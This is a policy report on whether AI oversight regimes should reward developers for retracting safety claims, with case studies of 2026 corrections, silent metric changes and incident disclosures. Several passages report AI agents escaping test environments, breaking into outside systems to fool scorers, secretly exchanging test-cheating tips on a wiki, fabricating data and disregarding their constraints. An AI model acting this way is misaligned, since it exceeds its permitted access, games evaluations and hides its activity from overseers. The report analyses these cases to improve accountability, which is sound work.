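# Should AI oversight regimes reward developers for retracting their own safety claims?

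## What is a safety claim, and what counts as retracting one?

AI developers publish statements about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work. A developer might say that a new model gives an amateur no real help in making a weapon, or that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests. Some of these statements turn out to be wrong. The developer can then say so in public, change the text without telling anyone, or wait for someone else to find the mistake. When a developer speaks up first, auditors, regulators and courts have to decide whether to penalise the error like any other or go easier on the developer for withdrawing its own statement.

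In this report, a safety claim is a developer's published statement about a model's risks, safeguards or capabilities, or about the tests used to assess them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They count only assertions that concern highly capable general-purpose models and are likely to inform regulation, technical standards or purchasing, and they exclude test scores that nobody uses to argue that a model is safe enough. The wider definition suits this report's question better because errors often start in a score or a test description and only later reach the conclusion.

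### Who makes the claims and who relies on them

The developers that matter most here work at the "frontier", which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. These developers make their safety claims mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than two hundred pages. A risk report appears at intervals and rates the risks of all the developer's models together. Launch posts on the company's website repeat the main findings for a wider public.

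Smaller developers publish cards too, though often with little in them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and about three quarters of the models had some safety-specific content. Much of that content was disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". A warning like that can hardly turn out to be wrong, so a developer has nothing to retract until it makes a claim specific enough to check.

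Brundage and colleagues point out that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. A hospital or government agency that buys access to a model rarely has the staff to test it. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI because they cannot quantify the risk. Investors also have money at stake. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was planning to list its shares that fall.

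Few of these readers can check what they read. Developers keep many details confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full description of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that developers who report that outside testers saw the model give no dangerous help with weapons almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. The developer is therefore often the first party able to notice that a claim is wrong, and sometimes the only one, which is the main reason to consider rewarding retraction.

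### Four ways for one sentence to fail

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Our tests show no meaningful help with weapons." Real claims come close to this, though developers usually speak of "uplift", the extra ability a person gets from the model beyond what textbooks and a web search would give. Anthropic asks experts to score uplift from 0, for nothing beyond those sources, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2. The word "meaningful" in the example implies a threshold somewhere on a scale like this.

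A safety claim fails if the test behind it was faulty. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may score low on a weapons test because it refuses, so the score doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. For this reason, Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version without those safeguards. Grading can also go wrong. One of the company's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis firms' screening. Anthropic warned that the automatic grader may reject workable designs and pass some that would never yield a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test.

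A safety claim can be misleading even when the test behind it was sound. If the developer tested the model with its filters on, but some users had access with the filters off, the published result does not describe what those users could get from the model. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for eleven months on platforms that some 50,000 people used to give feedback on its models.

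A developer may also have drawn the wrong inference from good data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the danger of AI automating research as very low. METR agreed with the rating, partly because of later test results, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". A developer who claims "our tests show X" asserts both that X is true and that the tests show it. If X is true but the tests don't show it, the developer still has the second assertion to retract.

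Finally, the model may have changed since the test. Developers often adjust models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding include the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. A dated claim about a named version remains true of that version, but it becomes misleading when the developer leaves it on a page that customers read as a description of the current product.

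### Five things a developer can do about it

Once the developer has doubts about the sentence, it can respond in several superficially similar ways. The table applies five of them to the example.

| Act | What the developer does | What it concedes about the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Posts a notice: "Do not rely on our weapons finding. The grading was broken." | The claim has lost its support |
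| Correction | Posts a notice: "The finding holds for biological weapons. We had not finished the chemical tests." | Part of the claim was wrong |
| Silent change | Replaces "no meaningful help" with "limited help" in the online file and posts no notice | Nothing |
| New estimate | Writes in a later document: "After new trials, we now rate the help as moderate." | Nothing; the claim may have been sound on the earlier evidence |
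| Weakened promise | Replaces "we will not release a model that gives meaningful help" with "we will weigh such help against the benefits" | Nothing; the promise concerned future conduct |

Only retractions and corrections are candidates for reward, because only they show readers that something they relied on was wrong. A retraction has to include the reason, because without it readers cannot judge whether other claims based on the same test should be retracted too.

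Some corrections do not hurt the developer that makes them. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its rating of "alignment risk", the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "low" to "very low" in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The change was public and dated. It made the summary match the body of the document, and it also made the model look safer. In April, the company had announced in the change list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it had removed a quotation that came from the wrong model. Any scheme that rewards corrections has to decide how much credit, if any, to give for ones this small.

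Developers often change their safety frameworks without clearly disclosing what changed. These documents set danger thresholds and promise what the developer will do when a model reaches one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of them. For 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The share drops to 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as notice. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced under the same address or version label, two of them with material changes. Language models did much of the coding, no second person coded independently, and the study leaves out system cards, so the percentages do not carry over to safety claims. However, regulators can still use Zhu's test of what a reader would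 learn to judge whether a developer has corrected a safety claim or merely altered it.

A retraction is harder to distinguish from a new estimate, since both can end with a worse rating. A developer retracts a claim when it concedes that the claim was wrong when published. If it says only that it would write something different today, it is making a new estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains both. The company raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low because recent incidents had made it less certain, which is a new estimate. The Next Web reported that it also retroactively changed its February rating because the earlier report had overlooked the platforms without filters, which is a correction. New evidence can lead to either act. Testing a stronger model gives a new estimate, while finding a bug in last year's trial calls for a retraction.

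Promises need separate treatment because they commit a developer to future conduct rather than report a fact. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Zhu found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Announcing such a change is better than staying silent about it, but the developer has not admitted an error, so a reward would be for lowering its own standards.

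Promises and claims overlap when a claim's meaning depends on a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon once covered a model that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and The Next Web reported that the company thinks its models may give significant help without meeting the new definition. In the invented example, the developer could redefine "meaningful" in its framework and leave the sentence in the system card unchanged. If the developer did not tell the card's readers, this would almost certainly count as a silent change to the claim.

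### Events and statements

An incident report describes what happened, when, who was affected and what the developer has done about it, whereas a retraction has to identify the sentence that readers should stop trusting. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026 after incidents during model testing, describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of its test environment, and a search through earlier test records for similar escapes.

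One event can call for both an incident report and a retraction. If a contractor obtains weapons advice through an unfiltered channel, the developer should report the breach. If the developer had claimed in its system card that the filters covered all traffic, it should also retract that claim. An incident report that doesn't mention the card does not do this. Either duty can also arise alone. A filter may fail in a way the developer had openly warned about, so there is no false claim to retract, and a grading bug may make a claim false without harming anyone.

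In a self-report, the developer tells an authority or the public about its own error before anyone else exposes it. In an outside discovery, an auditor, journalist, rival or regulator exposes it first. The miscounted survey answer was an outside discovery, since METR found it. If Anthropic then fixes the count with a public notice, that is a correction but not a self-report. Most arguments for a reward depend on this difference, because the public gains much less when a developer confesses after being caught.

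### What a reward could consist of

Auditing is one of two institutions that could give a retraction consequences. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, systems and statements to tell others whether they can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify frontier developers' safety claims with access to confidential material. Of the four levels of assurance they describe, current practice reaches the lowest at best. At that level, auditors spend a few weeks on the work and accept much of what the company tells them, so they can miss a false claim. Brundage and colleagues also note that financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud. A retraction alone does not show which of the two produced the claim.

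Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong. A liable developer may have to pay a fine to the state or compensation to people who suffered harm. A retraction can increase this risk because it is a written admission that an opponent can quote.

A reward could take three forms. The first is leniency, where a regulator reduces or waives the penalty for a developer that reports itself. The second is protection from lawsuits, which costs the state little but may leave an injured person without compensation. Brundage and colleagues discuss liability shields for developers that submit to audits, and warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad immunity in return for a shallow inspection. The third is positive credit. An auditor could count prompt corrections as evidence of sound practice, or a government could favour developers with a good record when it buys AI services.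 This would go further than Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

This sort of protection is often called a "safe harbor", a rule that shields a party from penalty or lawsuit if it meets stated conditions. In AI policy, the phrase first became familiar in another sense, as protection for outside researchers who probe released models for flaws. Companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts. The idea came from computer security, where firms offer similar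 protection to well-meaning hackers.

That safe harbor protects people who might expose a developer's mistake, and the developer can grant it. The other kind protects a developer that exposes its own mistake, and only those who could otherwise punish or sue the developer can grant it. The two can work together, because researchers who can test without fear are more likely to find mistakes, which gives the developer a reason to report them first. From here on, "safe harbor" means the second kind.

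## How do AI developers correct their safety claims today?

Some developers already correct their own safety claims. One may explain in a later document why an old rating was wrong, while another changes a number on a web page within hours of a launch without posting a notice. Most of the public examples, including the most serious one, are from Anthropic.

### A risk rating changed after six months

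The original claim appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company reported a "very low but not negligible" risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It relied partly on classifiers, filters that check conversations as they happen and block those that could help someone build such a weapon. Some users were exempt from the filters, and Anthropic said it vetted them manually.

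Neither safeguard covered the contractors who rated and tested the models. The Next Web reported that their traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so reviewers never saw the requests that the filters would have caught. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges without either safeguard. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers covered by the February rating.

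Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from exercises in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62 conversations that came from neither source, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That makes past harm unlikely, but a risk rating also has to account for what could have happened. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely, and it changed the February rating to "low".

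The August report gives the old rating, the new one, the reason for the change and enough detail to judge both ratings. But the passage takes some effort to find. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, traced the change to section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called it "a quiet retroactive downgrade". At least one copy of the February report on Anthropic's servers still has the old rating in its summary table, with no notice at the front.

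The correction was also slow. The gap ended in April, but the public did not learn that the rating was wrong until 14 August. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so an error that it waits to correct in the next report can remain for half a year.

No outsider had exposed the missing filters, so the re-rating was a self-report. In April, however, an outside tip had alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web treats the two failures separately. If the tip prompted a wider search that found the missing filters, Anthropic still reported the error first, but a regulator might want to know about the tip before giving the company credit.

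The August report also raised the rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", but this was a new estimate, not a correction. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which models had acted against real outside systems during tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi thought they didn't, because one step in Anthropic's argument put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

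### Mistakes admitted without naming a claim

In August, Anthropic also admitted mistakes that a reader cannot easily connect to any published sentence. One concerns the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which developers read to check what the model is doing. If the grading system used in training can see this reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good grade, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote that it thought it had stopped almost all leaks of reasoning to the grading system, but then found more. It estimated that the fault had affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. Anyone who relied on an earlier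 assessment of that model has to work out for themselves which conclusions this weakens.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of changes to its safety policy. In the entry for October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Leaving out these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and did not say which results were affected. In the same entry, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it announced that the new policy extended the deadline to six months.

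In August, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reported that the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism, called it fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing in more detail. Readers received the claim and a reason to doubt it on the same day, which is better than finding out later, but they still have to decide how much of the section to believe.

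### An objection from outside

METR objected to a different rating in the February report, the "very low" that Anthropic gave to the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also not dealt with the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

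METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report in response, so it published two reviews in May 2026, about three months after the original claim. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for the expected changes. An appendix explains how they differ, and METR recommends the original review to readers. This is useful because a developer that fixes its text after a bad review could otherwise make the reviewer look mistaken.

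Despite the expected changes, METR still found in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic could correct the miscounted survey answer in minutes, but it would need better evidence, not just an edit, to answer the larger objection.

According to thezvi, Anthropic rated the same risk as "low" in August, with less confidence than before. Axios quoted Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in what the models could do. That reason is about newer models, so in lowering its confidence Anthropic did not concede METR's point about February. No one, including METR, received a formal request to review the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside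 review since April, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so.

### Change lists in system cards

Anthropic lists most of its corrections, with dates, at the front of its system cards. It published the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026 with a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Seventeen days later it lowered the score to 74.01% because an improved program for detecting cheating had flagged nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked all nine as wrong without running the questions again.

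When several copies of the model worked on the test together, the program flagged eleven answers. Instead of marking them wrong, Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked solutions blocked. Sonnet still got five right, and this second score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic made matching changes to the card for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, and Opus got eight of its eleven right on the second attempt. Since the models could answer some flagged questions without the leaked solutions, marking every flagged answer wrong probably makes the corrected single-model scores slightly too low. Anthropic also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-model setup, so readers know the other setups may have the same fault.

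The Opus card shows that one word can change which models a safety commitment covers. Anthropic had written that it would prepare reports on sabotage risk for "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. On 10 February it changed this to "all future frontier models", saying this was the wording of the original commitment. A week later it released Sonnet 4.6, which it described as not a frontier model, with a short sabotage analysis instead of a full report. Anthropic also gave a separate reason for the shorter analysis, saying that Sonnet was no more capable than Opus 4.6 in any way relevant to sabotage. The entry recording the change quotes both wordings and identifies the older card, so anyone can check whether Anthropic restored the original commitment or narrowed it.

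Some corrections come very quickly. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April and amended it the next day. It removed a misattributed quotation, which had come from Opus 4.6, and updated its account of an outside assessment of the model by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report. On 10 April, Anthropic narrowed a statement in its separate risk update for the same model, which had described a test of one component of its monitoring system as a test of the whole system. This was a correction to a safety claim in the full sense, because readers could have believed that Anthropic had tested safeguards that it had not.

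The lists are less helpful when a developer doesn't say what was wrong. In June, Anthropic announced that it had corrected "a minor error" in its description of one chart in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without saying what the error was. Other entries for the same card are precise. Anthropic disclosed that it had described a change to the grading of one test, BenchCAD, although the published scores came from runs without that change. It also rewrote its account of a safeguard it had replaced since launch, keeping some discussion of the old version and marking it as such.

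Outsiders find errors in these cards too. One reader publicly asked Anthropic to check a chart in the Mythos Preview card. The caption said the chart showed a "dishonesty rate", with Mythos Preview highest at 80%, but the title and context suggested that the bars showed honesty. If so, the caption made the most honest model on the chart look like the least honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, treats the 80% as an honesty rate, up from 76% for Opus 4.6. The reader had also given the file to Opus 4.6 and asked for problems with the charts. It flagged this one first, so Anthropic could have easily caught the mistake with its own older model. The change list of 8 April does not mention the chart. jc-aiwiki.pages.dev records further corrections on 14 April without describing them.

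### A test withdrawn, with no claims attached

In February 2026, OpenAI disowned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix faults in real software. Developers quote the results as evidence of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so even a reader who knows about both can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

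OpenAI publicly explained why it was withdrawing SWE-bench Verified as a measure, but left others to decide how that affected the claims based on it, including claims by other companies. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, also from February, Anthropic reported scores of 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also used a hard subset of the problems to help test whether the model could automate AI research, which is a safety question. In June, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 still had a section on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had no obligation to drop the test because OpenAI had lost confidence in it, but a customer comparing the two companies' documents would find one of them relying on a measure that the other had rejected.

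### The Astra launch figures

OpenAI was much less open about the launch figures for its GPT-6 Astra model. It published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down and later republished it with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes for Fortune from copies in an internet archive. The hallucination rate in the table measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. FrontierMath tests mathematics and ExploitBench tests cyberattack skills.

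| Figure in the post | First version | After republication | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

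OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. But the higher ExploitBench score it had switched to came from a setting that customers could not buy, so OpenAI was considering a return to 5.5%.

Ordinary variation could explain some of the changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, said that details of a test often shift in the last days before a launch. Those details can greatly affect a score. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, another test in the post, measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of supporting tools and at 63% with the standard set. Some revisions also helped Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% on a health test. But while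 a shift of two points would hardly matter to a score near 80%, it nearly halves a hallucination rate of 4.2%. If the rate is that uncertain, OpenAI should have published a range.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the less innocent possibility that companies can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and publish the better result. Outsiders can't rule this out for the hallucination rate, because the Astra system card barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. The favourable figure disappeared within about a day, which counts against a deliberate plan to mislead. Even so, someone who copied down 2% on the first evening couldn't have learned from the post that OpenAI had gone back to 4.2%. The changes were unannounced and came to light only because an archive had kept the earlier versions and a journalist compared them.

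In Meta's best-known case, in 2025, the company denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted after leaving the company that it had "fudged" the results.

### Small corrections in no common format

Most of the corrections developers announce are small. In February and March 2026, Anthropic announced six changes to test scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. All six lowered the score, by at most 0.71 percentage points, and none would change a reasonable person's view of whether the models are safe. OpenAI's unannounced changes included the halved hallucination rate and a cut of nearly ten points to a rival's mathematics score. Of the corrections Anthropic volunteered, only the August re-rating and the narrower claim about monitoring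 clearly weakened an argument that its models were safe.

These cases can't show which developer makes the most mistakes, because there are too few of them and too many come from one company. Anthropic publishes lists of its errors, so anyone can count them. None of the cases comes from Google DeepMind or xAI, and The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. Those companies may have had less to correct, or may have made corrections without announcing them.

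Developers have no common format for correcting safety claims, and even Anthropic's own corrections vary in form. It publishes some versions of its safety policy with a marked-up comparison to the previous text, and it includes change lists in its system cards. It corrected the February risk rating deep inside the next risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has headings for the timing, publication, redaction and outside review of risk reports, but none for correcting them. Chen would like companies to report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score. For now, a regulator counting a developer's retracted safety claims would have to read every document the developer had published and compare it with any surviving old copies.

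## How were developers treated when they disclosed failures in 2026?

A developer deciding whether to admit a mistake will look at what happened to others that admitted theirs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three disclosures about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had acted outside their set limits. The disclosures concerned incidents rather than errors in published claims, but each cast doubt on how well the company controlled its models. The companies differed greatly in how much choice they had about whether to disclose.

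| | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's test runs | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| Had the affected party noticed? | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic had reached it | Yes, moderators were deleting pages in June |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | Weeks before publication, according to unnamed employees |
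| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 5 September |

### Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI knew

In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack might have affected its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

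Whether this was a self-report is debatable, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, though not who was behind it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that an internal alert started the investigation, but three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI also disclosed there that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what was happening.

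OpenAI disclosed the rest in stages. By 24 July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that AI executives wanted more details. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also used four accounts on other services. It published a 37-page report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the models could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

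OpenAI had restricted that review to the events of 7 to 13 July and given the investigators only a few days in its offices. METR still thanked OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent" by sharing about 1,300 agent transcripts. But the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said in Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

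### Anthropic went looking

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected anything, so they might never have found out without the search.

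Anthropic took six days to publish the incidents after identifying them, whereas OpenAI took one. But OpenAI was answering a question that Hugging Face had already raised in public, and Anthropic was under no such pressure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and contacted the affected organisations before publishing.

Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had disclosed by 9 September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

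The September assessment also retracted an earlier claim. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It now concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The assessment also qualified July's report that Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. At least one copy of the July post has a dated note correcting the name of a test, but no note about the retraction.

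Anthropic blamed both the incomplete search and the overconfident interpretation on its desire to disclose quickly. If regulators reward early disclosure, they should expect more first accounts that need correcting, and they will have to avoid punishing the corrections.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI deserved much less credit for its next disclosure. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a dormant German programming wiki to exchange messages, including tips on cheating in tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the activity.

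Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that Reuters reported the company's leadership had kept the matter hidden while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees or discouraged an investigation, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. The researchers also had circumstantial evidence, since the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI appeared on the site.

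OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared. It also blamed the lack of a common standard, writing in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. This explanation has some merit. The European code that OpenAI had signed covers security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web noted that the wiki posts did not fit neatly into its categories.

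However, OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but would not say when. The report was a confidential self-report if it arrived before 4 September, but only a response to an outside discovery if it arrived later. The date also matters because two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

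### A promise to report sooner

On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misalignment, along with six new cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. An experimental model wrote itself instructions to disregard its constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data during training. Another model used a leaked access key and, when it still couldn't find the earnings figures, made them up. Models also uploaded data to public sites without asking, and exchanged answers between training samples that should have been separate. In the sixth case, cooperating agents put a workbook online despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it.

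Fried and Sabin (2026) describe OpenAI's new disclosure deadlines in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the company then places on one of three tracks. It promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer and will generally concern complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident, which did most to prompt the new procedure, both involved third parties, so the short deadlines might well not have applied to them.

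OpenAI's own teams also decide whether a case should be disclosed and how much investigation it needs. The company may publish an initial notice before the investigation ends, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons. An employee who thinks it has wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leadership, which, according to Reuters, was responsible for the company's silence about the wiki. OpenAI says it favours transparency when the significance of an incident is uncertain, and wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers.

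### What the states did

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's first statement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve evidence, stop the kind of test that had led to the attack and protect whistleblowers. They thought OpenAI had been too slow to recognise its own agents. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), which announced the letter, also accused the company of playing down the breach and being vague about it.

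The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, on 24 August. Three of the sixteen requests in *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) refer to or quote OpenAI's July post. One, for example, uses the wording of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used exposed credentials on other services, and demands every document on the subject. Detailed disclosure can therefore make an investigation easier, although the Hugging Face attack would probably have led to one anyway.

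Alabama's subpoena also ordered OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no date limit and is not confined to the Hugging Face test. Alabama may want these people as witnesses, and it had signed the letter asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But companies often learn of their errors from employees, and some employees could be less willing to speak up if a state might obtain their names.

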